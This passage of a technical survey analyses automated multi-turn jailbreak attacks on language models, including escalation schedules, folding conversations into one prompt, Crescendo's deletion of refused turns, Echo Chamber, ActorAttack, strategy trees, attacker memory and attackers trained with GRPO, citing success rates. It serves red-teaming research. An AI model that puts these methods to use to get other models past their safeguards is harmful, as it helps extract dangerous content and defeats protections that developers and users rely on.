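| 1, 1, 2, 4 | 96% | 28% | 54% | 84% |
| 1, 1, 3, 4 | 20% | 74% | 74% | 71% |
| 1, 2, 2, 4 | 88% | 10% | 90% | 79% |
| 1, 2, 4, 4 | 54% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 1, 3, 3, 4 | 86% | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| 1, 3, 4, 4 | 86% | 84% | 84% | 80% |

The even schedule has the best average, but on Llama-3 it reached only 68%, compared with 96% for the 1, 1, 2, 4 schedule. On Qwen2, the even schedule reached 100% and the uneven one 28%. Llama-3 was also very sensitive to small changes in the schedule. Changing 1, 1, 2, 4 to 1, 1, 3, 4 cut the rate from 96% to 20%. Li and colleagues suggest that the schedules that work on the more resistant models keep the early rounds mild and so avoid triggering a refusal too soon.

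Some of Qwen2's low attack success rates come from counting only the last round. With the 1, 2, 2, 4 schedule, the attack succeeded on 90% of goals in round two but only 10% in round four. Counting a success in any round would have given a rate of at least 90%.

Some of the spread also comes from chance, or variation in the questions drawn. All seven schedules begin with the same step, yet Mistral's success rate in round one ranged from 38% to 80%. Two schedules with the same first two steps scored 10% and 42% in round two on Llama-3. The even rise was also tested in the experiment on order, where it reached 82% on Llama-3 instead of 68%, and 74% on ChatGLM instead of 96%. Differences of 20 or 30 points between schedules therefore mean little. The drop from 96% to 20% is much larger than any of these differences.

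When one script fails to break a model, the tester learns very little about how another would do, even one that sends the same number of messages over the same range of sensitivity. Someone who had tried only the 1, 1, 3, 4 schedule on Llama-3 would have called the model fairly robust. Running all seven schedules and counting a goal as achieved if any of them worked would give an average success rate of at least 96% across the seven targets, compared with 90% for the best single schedule, but it would take several times as many messages.

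Nearly all the models targeted in the three experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested is GPT-5, from August 2025. In Feng and colleagues' tests, untrained attacks rarely worked on GPT-6-Astra. The success rates above are not evidence about current models, and none of these experiments shows whether current models are as sensitive to pace.

### Does a script need the conversation?

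If a script's messages don't depend on the replies, sending them all as one long message might work just as well. Researchers have tested this by removing different parts of the conversation.

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), a method that removes the model's replies from a conversation and copies all the user's messages into one prompt. The prompt presents the messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or Python code, and asks the target to answer each in order. The paper applies M2S to MHJ, a collection of 537 successful jailbreak conversations written by people, and tests both the original conversations and the single-prompt versions on four models.

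The headline result is a gain of 17.5 points on GPT-4o, from 71.5% to 89.0%. That figure takes the best of the three formats for each conversation, so it compares three attempts with one. Individual formats ranged from 7.8 points worse than the original conversation to 14.3 points better. The rate rose in six of the twelve pairings of format and model and fell in the other six, and the average gain was about 2 points. On two further collections, the rate rose in 16 of 24 pairings and fell in six. Removing the replies therefore did little harm to the attacks on these older models on average, and often helped them slightly.

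Folding may still weaken the answers. Ha and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the share of replies scoring 1 fell in ten of the twelve MHJ pairings, by as much as 16 points. The judge also scored only the last reply of the original conversation, whereas the reply to a folded prompt contains answers to every message, including any harmful answers that would have come earlier.

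The researchers argue that some tactics, such as telling the model to continue after a refusal, need real turns, but they have little evidence for this. That tactic appears in 18 conversations, and folding took the score from high to zero in one of them and from zero to high in two.

A folded prompt is also easier for a filter to catch. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, rated 66.1% of the original conversations safe, compared with 56.6% to 58.5% of the folded prompts, depending on the format.

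*Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) tested a template that splits a question into fragments, and compared sending them over real turns with sending them in a single message. Real turns worked best on almost all the models, though the single message remained fairly effective. A single prompt made to look like a conversation, with typical replies copied from earlier runs, did better than the plain single message. The replies may therefore have contributed to the attack's success, which makes sense because the template relies on the model to put the fragments together.

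Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, instead removed the beginning of successful attacks. They sent only the last few messages in a new conversation, let the target write new replies, and looked for the shortest ending that worked about as well as the full attack. On average, about half the messages were enough. In two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough in more than half the cases, and 111 successful five-turn attacks needed an average of about two and a half messages.

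This estimate may be too low, because replies are random and every length tried gives a short ending another chance to succeed by luck. The conversations also came from attackers that read replies, and Wei and colleagues note that the discarded turns may have been necessary to find the later messages. But a script's author doesn't have to find those messages again, so many scripts could probably be shorter than the conversations they come from.

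Extra history can even make an attack less effective. Wei and colleagues resumed failed attacks by X-Teaming, a system of cooperating attacker models, from their highest-scoring turn. Across six targets, this raised the success rate by an average of 10.5 points with the full history up to that turn, and by 17.4 points with a shortened history. On GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer targets, the gains were 11.3 and 20.1 points.

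*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a conclusion more favourable to long conversations. Its collection contains 10,389 pre-written conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. It started from 2,201 conversations in existing collections, some written by people. Fine-tuned models then wrote new conversations without seeing any replies, and another model reworded borderline cases. These multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn attacks written for the same goals by a different program, ADV-LLM, and the gap widened with the number of turns. In one category, six-turn conversations led by 44.8 points.

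The study's design favours the multi-turn conversations. Song and colleagues kept a new conversation only if it had already succeeded against most of their test models, but they didn't filter the single-turn attacks this way. The two sets of attacks also came from different sources, so they differ in more than the number of turns. The 44.8-point lead was measured on the five categories in which single-turn attacks did worst, where a large gap was most likely.

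A smaller test in the same paper avoids the selection. Song and colleagues gave their trained generators 50 new goals and compared the resulting conversations with the original one-message requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose from 8.0% to 20.8% with two to six turns, but only to 14.8% with seven to ten. On Qwen3-8B it rose from 8.0% to 14.8%, and on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 14.0% to 16.8%. These gains are much smaller, even though the one-message requests had no jailbreak wording to help them succeed. Longer conversations did not consistently do better.

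The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. On the main collection, one judge put the DeepSeek model's failure rate at 83.3% and another put it at 26.6%. In a check by human reviewers, the judge that reported the higher rate flagged 60% of that model's harmless replies, while the other agreed with the reviewers only 13.4% of the time.

How much real turns help seems to depend on both the target model and the request. They helped a lot against GPT-4o Mini on requests about illegal activities, where the last message almost never worked alone. They added little, or made the attack less successful, where a single message already worked most of the time.

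### What scripts offer and what they cannot express

Fixed scripts are easy to run and repeat. Kumarappan and Mujoo's whole set takes 7,500 messages per target and needs no attacker model during the test, and a developer can send the same messages again after every update. Writing conversations in advance also makes large collections practical. Song and colleagues contrast their 10,389 conversations with two interactive collections of 537 and 2,037. Their scripts also worked on models that were not used to select them. On GPT-4.1-mini, 74.8% succeeded at the first attempt according to one judge and 80.4% according to another.

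A script sends every target the same messages, so it allows a clean comparison between models, but only on that script. With the 1, 1, 2, 4 schedule, Llama-3 fails on 96% of goals and Qwen2 on 28%. The ranking reverses with the even schedule, where Llama-3 fails on 68% and Qwen2 on 100%. A developer who uses one script to compare two versions of a model could mistake a change in sensitivity to the pace of escalation for a change in safety.

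A fixed script can't soften a message after a refusal or follow up on an unexpected detail. It also can't stop once it has succeeded, as it needed to on Qwen2, where the harmful answers came in round two. Attacks such as Crescendo also escalate, but a language model writes each message after reading the target's last reply.

Some scripts also assume the target has cooperated. A message that asks for a summary of "the steps you described" makes no sense if the target described none. Song and colleagues had a model rate how naturally conversations flowed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scripts scored 0.95 on GPT-4.1-mini, which rarely refuses outright, and 0.71 on Llama-3.1-8B, which tends to give short, flat refusals. The score for ActorAttack, which they ran so that it wrote its messages during the conversation, fell half as much, from 0.88 to 0.76.

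A larger library of scripts helps with some of these limits, since a failure that one order or pace misses may turn up with another, but how much it helps depends on which scripts it contains. Song and colleagues' collection spreads its topics evenly over 26 categories of harm, but more than 90% of its conversations belong to two broad types, gradual escalation and role-play. The selection rule narrows the collection further, because a new conversation was added only if it succeeded in at least 75% of the model-judge pairings, which used four small open models. This rule favours scripts that work on many models and would tend to discard one that breaks only a single model. A script's success can vary widely between models, as it did for the 1, 1, 2, 4 schedule, which worked almost every time on Llama-3 and seldom on Qwen2.

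## What changes when a language model plans and writes the attack?

Instead of filling in a script, a tester can give an ordinary language model a goal and written instructions and let it compose the messages. The model needs no further training and can, in principle, write any message at any point. In practice, it writes some kinds of message often and others so rarely that no test of practical size would include one. Its instructions, the examples in them and its original training determine which kinds are rare. When a prompted attacker misses a failure, it could probably have written the conversation that triggers the failure but was unlikely to do so.

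### One prompt, many rewrites

PAIR, which rewrites a single prompt from feedback, already had several parts that later attackers use. Its attacker model writes a short assessment with each new prompt, explaining how the prompt improves on earlier ones. The attacker's instructions come in three versions, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority, and each version gives example prompts and reasons they might work. By default, PAIR runs 30 separate streams of up to three attempts each, so it sends at most 90 queries per goal.

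The experiments in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* suggest that much of PAIR's success came from those instructions. Against the small open model Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 goals, and the role-play version found 82 of the 88. Removing the examples lowered the success rate from 93% to 76% and made the prompts more direct and less inventive. Removing the self-assessment lowered it to 87%, which may not be a real change, since the intact attacker scored 93% in this test and 88% in the first test above.

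Refining a prompt over many attempts helped PAIR little. It was most likely to succeed on the first or second attempt in a stream, and streams of more than 50 attempts did worse because the attacker kept repeating itself. PAIR's default settings therefore favour many short streams over a few long ones.

### Writing the next message from the last reply

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, used this kind of attacker in a multi-turn conversation. In their attack, Crescendo, the attacker model varies its messages but not its strategy. Its instructions are to escalate gradually, as most scripts do, and to build on what the target has just written.

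The program keeps two records of the conversation. With $H^{\text{att}}$ for the attacker's record and $H^{\text{tar}}$ for the history that the target sees,

$$q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, \sigma, H^{\text{att}}_{t-1}), \qquad r_t \sim \mathcal{V}(\cdot \mid q_t, H^{\text{tar}}_{t-1}).$$

The strategy $\sigma$ has no subscript because it never changes. If the target answers, the program adds the message and reply to the target's history, and adds the message, a summary of the reply and a judge's score to the attacker's record. If the target refuses, the program deletes the message from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's record, marked as refused.

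In the detective-novel case, the attacker might ask how the genre usually hides a culprit, and the chatbot might reply that suspicion tends to fall last on a minor character such as the gardener. The next message asks what readers make of the gardener. If the attacker then asks whether the gardener lied to the police and the chatbot declines to answer, the program removes that exchange, so the chatbot has no record of declining. The attacker then tries another question, such as how the novel describes the gardener's evening.

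Russinovich and colleagues allow ten rounds and ten deletions per run. In their published algorithm, a refused question uses up a round, so a run never sends more than ten messages to the target, and the separate limit on deletions never takes effect.

A small experiment on Llama-2 70B shows why the attack relies on the target's own words. The goal was to make the model write a paragraph containing a certain swear word. The first message asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for a history of the word, and the third for a paragraph "using it". The researchers estimated the chance of success by comparing the probabilities that the reply would begin with "Sure" or with "I", which usually opens a refusal from this model. The estimate was 99.9% after both earlier turns and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when the last message named the word instead of saying "it".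 This is one example on one old model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough sign of what follows. A script could also have produced all three messages.

A single run of Crescendo doesn't reliably show what it can find. Across 50 AdvBench tasks on GPT-4, 56.2% of runs succeeded, but at least one of the ten runs per task succeeded on 98% of the tasks. The instructions were the same each time, so single runs failed because of random variation in what the attacker and target wrote.

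Crescendo can also find failures that remain after a model is defended against single-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* tested it on a model protected by circuit breakers, which had cut the average success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8%.

The automated attack still scored 54.2%. However, the models that scored it in this 2025 paper did not always apply the paper's definition of success, so the researchers carried out five more attacks by hand and checked those themselves.

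Other attackers vary more than the wording. Chain of Attack deletes and replaces turns that went badly and, according to Li and colleagues, also revises its strategy as it goes. GOAT's attacker model reads each reply, reasons in plain language about what failed and chooses what to do next from a fixed list of tactics, so its strategy can change from turn to turn.

*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that opens by hinting at the topic and the kind of text wanted, without stating the goal. The opening message asks the target for several answers at once. The attacker picks the passage closest to the goal, asks the target to expand on it, and repeats this with each new reply. With the detective novel, the opening might mention an inheritance and a garden gate and ask for four versions of a book-club summary. If the third version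 has the most about the gardener, the attacker asks for more on its second paragraph. The attacker thus gets four possible directions from one query instead of four, but follows only one of them.

Alobaid and colleagues tested Echo Chamber on 12 tasks and seven OpenAI and Google models from 2025. It succeeded in 45.0% of attempts, compared with 28.6% for Crescendo. Judging from the percentages, each attack was tried about once per task and model, so Echo Chamber's lead amounts to roughly a dozen successes. Crescendo did better on fraud and manipulation (66.7% versus 50.0%), while Echo Chamber alone succeeded on misinformation (25.0%). A tester who used only Echo Chamber because of its higher overall score would have missed some of the failures that Crescendo found.

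### Planning a route before the conversation

ActorAttack separates planning from writing. The attacker model lists "actors", meaning people or things connected to the goal, and plans a line of questions about each. For the detective novel, the actors might be the murder weapon, the victim's lawyer and the author's notebooks. Questions about the weapon could cover where the family kept it, who had a key and who noticed that it was missing. Each actor gives a different route to the same answer, so the search now varies the whole line of questions rather than just the next message.

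Li and colleagues tested two parts of this design separately, on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. When they raised the number of actors from one to five, attack success rose on every model, with smaller gains as they added more. They then fixed the number of actors at three and removed the reasoning chain, which builds up context step by step along each path, and success dropped substantially on all three models. They conclude that the reasoning chain contributes more than the variety of paths.

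Extra paths may raise the success rate simply because they give the attacker more attempts. Li and colleagues count a goal as achieved if any candidate reaches the threshold, so five actors give the attacker up to five chances. If every path worked 40% of the time, independently of the others, one to five paths would succeed on 40%, 64%, 78%, 87% and 92% of goals. That curve also rises and flattens, even though five different paths in this example do no better than five tries at the same one. To show that variety matters, the experiment would have needed to compare five actors with five conversations about a single actor.

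X-Teaming divides the work among several models. One writes plans, another carries them out in conversation, a verifier scores the replies, and a fourth component rewrites messages that did badly. Li and colleagues used X-Teaming to compare three ways of deciding what to do, which they call A1, A2 and A3.

In A1, the program follows one fixed plan. In A2, it picks from a pool of plans with an epsilon-greedy bandit, a rule that usually takes the plan with the best scores so far and occasionally takes one at random. In A3, a language model replaces the bandit and reasons over the whole history of the interaction. All three versions had seven turns and the same number of retries, and used DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker's model. The table gives the percentage of 100 JailbreakBench goals that each version achieved.

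| Target | A1: one fixed plan | A2: pool of plans, chosen by score | A3: pool of plans, chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 81 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 64 | 82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 27 | 34 | 47 |

With 100 goals, a gap of four or even ten points on one target could be due to chance, but the order is the same on all four targets. The second step brought the larger gain on every target except Llama-3.3-70B.

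The cause of the gains is harder to identify because several things change at each step, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Going from A1 to A2 adds more plans and a way to react to scores. Going from A2 to A3 changes both what makes the choice and what it observes, from a bandit that gets only a number for each plan to a language model that gets the full text. The experiment has no version with a single plan and a model that reads the replies, which would help separate these effects. The 28-point gain on GPT-4o is therefore evidence for the combination, but it doesn't show how much came from planning and how much from reading the replies.

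### Libraries and trees of strategies

An attacker can also reuse strategies from earlier goals, as AutoDAN-Turbo does by keeping a library of those it has found. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) classes AutoDAN-Turbo, like PAIR, as a single-turn attack. In that paper's tests, it succeeded on 71.1% of HarmBench goals against Qwen2.5-7B but only 3.8% against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, so a library that works well against one model may be nearly useless against another.

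*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) argues that a flat library of strategies tends to fill up with minor variations on the same approach. Its system arranges strategies in a tree. The root is the overall aim, the branches are broad categories, such as exploiting cognitive biases, and the leaves are specific strategies the program can carry out. For each leaf, the program records a success rate on 50 test questions and the most common reason for failure.

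In every round, the program either refines an existing strategy or invents a new one. It refines the most successful strategy whose success rate exceeds a threshold and which it has refined fewer than twice. With $n$ strategies so far and a maximum of 15, the threshold is

$$\max\left\{0.4\left(1-\tfrac{n}{15}\right),\ 0.1\right\}.$$

To qualify, a strategy needs a success rate above 24% when the tree has six strategies, but only the minimum of 10% when it has twelve. If none qualifies, a language model reads the whole tree and proposes a different strategy, either within an existing category or in a new one.

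This rule favours strategies that work on many goals. A strategy that succeeded on only two of the 50 questions would score 4% and never qualify for refinement, even if no other strategy could find those two failures. It would stay in the tree and go through the final test, but only in its unrefined form.

To test whether the tree structure helped, Li, Li and Shao replaced the tree with a flat list and kept the same limits on strategies and attempts. The success rate fell from 87.6% to 71.8% on GPT-4o, but it fell much less on two open models, from 92.0% to 87.8% and from 96.4% to 94.8%. These tests used single prompts that combine text and an image, so they don't show what a strategy tree would add in a conversation.

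The same work compares reusing finished prompts with reusing strategies. Prompts made for the open model DeepSeek-VL succeeded on only 18.8% of questions when sent to GPT-4o. When the program used the strategies it had found on DeepSeek-VL to write new prompts for GPT-4o, it succeeded on 81.6%. Part of that gap exists because the program could revise the new prompts up to five times against GPT-4o but did not revise the old ones against it. Still, 81.6% is close to the 87.6% it achieved with strategies developed on GPT-4o itself. The program could therefore find most of the strategies that worked on GPT-4o, or others about as good, by attacking a much weaker model.

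A prompt may not follow the strategy it was written for. TreeTeaming uses a checker to reject prompts that depart from their strategy. A human reviewer judged that 27 of 200 prompts had done so, and the checker had let 15 of those 27 through. A report that lists successes by strategy can therefore credit some of them to the wrong strategy.

A tree of strategies is easy to confuse with a tree of dialogues. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) uses a third kind, in which each node is a different wording of the same prompt.

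| Tree | What a node holds | What its child holds | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies (TreeTeaming) | A category or approach | A more specific approach | An idea |
| Prompts (TAP) | The wording of one message | A rewritten message | The goal and some wording |
| Dialogues | A partial conversation | The same conversation, one turn longer | Every earlier message and reply |

With the detective novel, a strategy tree might have "claim a professional reason to know" as a category and "pose as the book's translator" as a leaf, which the program could use in many conversations. A node in a dialogue tree would be a single conversation, such as one in which the chatbot has already said that the gardener's alibi is false, and each of its children would continue that conversation with a different question. Dropping the translator strategy rules out every conversation that would have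 used it, whereas dropping one dialogue loses only the history that led there, and another branch can still pose as the translator. But a search over a strategy tree can't return to turn three of a promising conversation, because the tree doesn't store conversations.

### What the attacker remembers

After a refusal, removing the refused message from the target's history usually helps. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked how much the attacker should remember about the failed attempt. In their method, R³, a judge gives each reply a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score doesn't exceed the highest so far, the program deletes the turn from the target's history and tries again, up to a retry limit. A separate model keeps short notes on what the attacker tried, why it failed and which approaches are left to try. The attacker works from these notes instead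 of the transcript.

Crescendo's published algorithm keeps refused questions in the attacker's record, so Novikova and colleagues are not quite right that existing attackers see the same history as the target. R³ also records the reason for each rejection, and it rejects answers that made no progress as well as outright refusals.

They removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Each score below is the average of two tests, one against Llama-3-8B and one against GPT-4o, with up to five attempts per goal.

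| Version | ASR@5 |
|---|---|
| Deletes failed turns and keeps notes on them | 51.1% |
| Deletes failed turns, works from the transcript and gets the judge's reason for each rejection | 48.3% |
| Deletes failed turns and forgets them | 36.1% |
| Keeps notes but never deletes a turn | 35.6% |

Deleting failed turns from the conversation while keeping a memory of them for the attacker gained about 15 points. Deleting them without remembering them was hardly better than leaving them in, presumably because the attacker then tends to write the same failing message again. Remembering without deleting did no better, perhaps because the target's refusals stayed in the conversation.

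The form of the memory seems to matter much less. The Llama-3 test used only 15 tasks, so one task can change the average by more than three points, which is larger than the gap between the top two versions. The notes reduced R³'s token use per task by about 20% compared with the version that forgot its failures. They can also mislead the attacker. In unsuccessful runs, the attacker sometimes moved to a safer topic, got good answers, and recorded that topic as the productive direction, so the original goal gradually disappeared from the notes.

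The runs also show that a judge's score can be a weak guide for a search. The program rejected about half of all messages, and in most multi-turn runs it used up its retries. On HarmBench goals, a conversation that had scored above the lowest fifth of the scale was two to five times as likely to succeed later, but higher scores added little. Conversations that reached 80 or more without succeeding went on to succeed only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked between 40 and 60. The acceptance rule probably explains part of this, because after a score of 90 almost nothing counts as an improvement. The attacker then uses its retries on messages that the program rejects, including some that might have led to success.

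R³ scored higher than Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack on most targets with the same limit of 20 queries per run, but all the targets were older models. Novikova and colleagues suggest that a provider could defend against R³ by keeping its own record of refused exchanges, so that deleting them would no longer help the attacker.

### The limits of the attacker model

A prompted attacker may refuse to write attacks. Russinovich and colleagues warn that safety training can make a model resist writing Crescendo attacks, and Alobaid and colleagues saw Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes refuse to write attacks or to judge them. If the program records a refusal to write an attack as a failed attack, it counts the target as having resisted a message it never received. An attacker that refuses a fifth of the goals can't succeed on more than 80% of them, however weak the target is. Refusals are also likely to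 cluster on the most dangerous goals, where testers most need results. A test report should therefore count the attacker's refusals separately.

For the same reason, a more capable model isn't always a better attacker. With Vicuna-13B as the target, PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals when Mixtral wrote the prompts, 78% when Vicuna did and 69% when GPT-3.5 did. Its developers suggest that safety training made GPT-3.5 less effective, and that it was easier to make the open models follow the required output format. In Novikova and colleagues' tests, Crescendo did worse with the larger of two Mistral attackers on all six HarmBench targets, but each gap was only a few goals, and results on the smaller task set were mixed. GOAT did better with the larger model on four of the six.

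Skill in carrying out a strategy can matter more than skill in choosing one. TreeTeaming uses one model to choose strategies and another to write the prompts. Against one large open model, a stronger prompt-writing model raised the success rate by 13.4 points, while a stronger strategy-choosing model raised it by 4.2. A strategy that seems useless may therefore have failed only because its prompts were poorly written.

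A list of tactics narrows the search in a different way. Novikova and colleagues class GOAT among the attacks that depend on predefined strategies. Its attacker could write something outside the list, but its instructions direct it back to the listed tactics on every turn. A single entry can matter a great deal. If PAIR's developers had not thought of role-play, the tool might have found far fewer of its 88 successes on Vicuna, and its results would not have shown what was missing. TreeTeaming can add to its own list, but its language model has to generate each addition, and the program has only 11 image tools to carry it out.

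A plan that is never revised has a similar weakness. In the Contextual Interaction Attack, a model writes all the questions before the target replies to any. In Russinovich and colleagues' tests, with GPT-4 writing the messages for both attacks, it succeeded in 35.6% of runs against GPT-4 and 42.4% against Gemini Pro, compared with 56.2% and 82.6% for Crescendo. Crescendo reads the target's replies, but it also had worked examples, scores and the option of deleting refused turns, so reading the replies accounts for only part of the difference. With ten runs per task, the gap narrowed to 82% versus 98% of tasks on GPT-4 and 92% versus 100% on Gemini Pro, so new plans succeeded on most of the tasks that a single plan missed.

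## What does training the attacker add, and what does its reward leave out?

Training can change a prompted attacker's habits, while running more tests doesn't. The attacker holds many practice conversations, a program scores them, and training updates the attacker's weights to make messages like those in the high-scoring conversations more likely. Most of the search then happens during training, before the test.

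Training can make an attacker much more successful. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the same attack instructions before and after training. Against GPT-4.1, its success rate on HarmBench rose from 37.0% to 84.5%. A 14-billion-parameter version rose from 60.0% to 91.0%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without its safety training reached only 55.0%, so removing a model's own refusals was no substitute for training it to attack.

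### How practice scores change the weights

Many of these attackers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that first appeared in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning. For each goal, the attacker produces a group of $G$ practice conversations, called rollouts, and each receives a reward $R_i$. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

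The result, $\hat{A}_i$, is the rollout's advantage, and "std" is the standard deviation. Suppose an attacker holds four conversations with the bookshop assistant, and the reward measures how much of the novel's ending the assistant gives away. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.245.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.82 |
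| 2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.63 |

The update makes the messages in rollout 4 more likely and those in rollouts 1 and 2 less likely. Rollout 3 has no direct effect, even though it drew a hint from the assistant. If the other three rollouts had scored zero, rollout 3 would have had an advantage of 1.73, more than rollout 4 has here.

To keep any one update small, GRPO maximises

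$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\left(\rho_i\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of the attacker's messages under the new weights, divided by their probability under the weights that produced them. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a good rollout more likely stops increasing the objective once the rollout is 1.2 times as likely as it was. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the attacker for drifting far from its starting model. In practice, the same calculation runs word by word.

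If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. This is most often a problem when failures are rare. An attacker that picks bookshop messages at random completes S-A-C-P-C once in 1,024 conversations, so if only the full ending is rewarded, about one in 256 groups of four would contain a success. Training can make an occasional success common, but the attacker has very little to learn from if the starting model never succeeds. Rewarding partial progress helps, provided that progress leads towards the failure.

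### Writing every message in advance

SEMA, the open-loop attacker from February 2026, applies GRPO to a complete list of messages. Safety-trained models refuse to write attacks, and less restricted ones often get the list format wrong, so SEMA first began each output with "1." and let the model continue. It then fine-tuned the model on these lists without filtering them. A small Llama model that skipped this stage kept refusing and learned no attacks.

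In the second stage, the program sends each list to a practice target, and GPT-4.1-mini rates the last reply from 0 to 1 on three scales. The reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Alignment}\times(\text{Risk}+\text{Detail}),$$

plus a bonus for a readable list. Alignment measures whether the reply still answers the original goal. A reply with ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 earns 0.63. If the conversation has wandered off and alignment is only 0.1, the same risk and detail earn 0.07.

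Changing this reward changed what the attacker learned. In *SEMA*'s tests with a 3-billion-parameter attacker, removing the alignment rating cut average success on AdvBench from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often. When the attacker was rewarded only for avoiding refusals, it avoided them entirely by asking harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms, and so found no failures.

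The full reward depends only on the last reply, so a harmful answer on turn three receives no reward if the last reply is harmless. It also gives the same score to the hundredth copy of a successful approach as to a new one.

With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, SEMA succeeded on 79.8% of HarmBench goals at the first attempt. Jigsaw Puzzles, a fixed script, reached 62.3%, Crescendo 47.8% and X-Teaming 44.7%. SEMA led by more on some other targets, but those comparisons are less fair to the closed-loop attacks, because Crescendo and most of the others adapted their messages to GPT-4.1-mini's replies even when another model was the target.

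Training by trial and error also seems to help the attacker more than training on good examples. On AdvBench, SEMA averaged 80.1% over three targets, while a version fine-tuned on successful conversations averaged 31.0%.

### Does a trained attacker need to read the replies?

SEMA's attacker can break many models without reading their replies during the test. The same list of prompts often works on several models. Of the HarmBench attacks that succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B, 87.6% also succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini.

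But SEMA does receive feedback during training, where every reward depends on the target's replies. It can learn how a typical target responds to a given opening, which leaves less to learn from the conversation itself. If so, reading replies during an attack should help most when the target behaves differently from the one used in training.

Results from SEMA-Auto, SEMA's October 2026 successor, which reads replies, fit this expectation. Feng and colleagues trained both attackers against Llama-3.1-8B. Their results on that model were close, with SEMA ahead on AdvBench (79.0% versus 77.5%) and SEMA-Auto ahead on HarmBench (77.4% versus 73.0%). On the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which neither had trained against, SEMA-Auto led by 21.2 points on AdvBench and 23.3 on HarmBench. The attackers differ in number of turns as well as access to replies, since SEMA-Auto may use up to ten turns and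 SEMA sends seven.

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, from June 2026, trains a closed-loop attacker first on single messages, then on conversations of up to five turns. Each turn is a separate training example with its own reward, based on how far that turn's reply meets the goal, and the conversation ends early if the reward exceeds 0.9. A second reward measures how coherent the attacker's own messages are and how well they stick to the goal and the instructed strategy. The program normalises the two rewards separately before adding them, so that the one with the larger spread doesn't dominate the sum.

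Bullwinkel and colleagues then compared this attacker with SEMA on three small models that their attacker had not trained against. On HarmBench, their attacker led by 9.0 to 10.5 points on all three. On AdvBench, SEMA led on two, by 2.5 and 8.3 points. Both attackers had trained on AdvBench goals, so the researchers suggest that reading replies helps an attacker handle unfamiliar goals. That is plausible, but training against GPT-4.1, a stronger target than SEMA's, could have the same effect.

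In multi-turn training, the attacker often began to answer the harmful request itself instead of writing a message that would get the target to answer it. The second reward exists partly to prevent this. The program now gives a message zero reward if it contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which usually indicate such an answer. This also discourages real attacks in those formats, such as M2S's folded prompts.

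### Which turn earned the score?

Basic GRPO computes one advantage for a whole conversation and applies it to every message. Suppose the attacker in the detective case asks about the weather, then about the gardener's alibi, then about the will, and the chatbot names the culprit. All three messages become more likely, including the one about the weather. With enough training the error should average out, because conversations without the weather question succeed just as often. But a group contains only a few conversations, so in the short run training reinforces some useless messages by chance. Working out how much each message contributed is called credit assignment.

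*Not All Turns Matter* (He et al., May 2026) measured the problem by removing one earlier turn at a time from a conversation, keeping the last message, and having the target write a new final reply. In successful attacks, removing a turn made the final reply safe in 47.1% of cases, and the other 52.9% of turns counted as redundant. In failed attacks, removing a turn led to a harmful reply 5.9% of the time, so a few turns had apparently been preventing the attack from succeeding.

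These shares are rough. If two turns do the same job, each looks redundant because the other is still there. A useless turn can also look essential if the new reply is safe by chance.

Their attacker, TRACE, uses the same removal test in training. In a successful conversation, a turn gets more credit the more removing it lowers the harmfulness of the final reply. In a failed conversation, a turn gets more blame if it strayed from the topic, or if its message was more or less openly harmful than usual for that stage of a successful attack. Any turn that draws a refusal gets a separate penalty. The table shows the average success rate over three targets and three test sets as the researchers added each part.

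| Version of the attacker | ASR@1 |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 29.0% |
| Plain GRPO | 72.4% |
| Plus credit by turn in successes | 77.5% |
| Plus blame by turn in failures | 81.6% |
| Plus penalty for refusals | 85.0% |

Plain GRPO accounts for 43 of the 56 points gained, and finer credit assignment for the other 13. But the finer credit assignment also reduces coverage. Its blame rule uses past successes as the norm, so among failed conversations it penalizes the unusual ones most, even if they came close to succeeding. This gives the attacker less incentive to develop kinds of attack that haven't worked yet.

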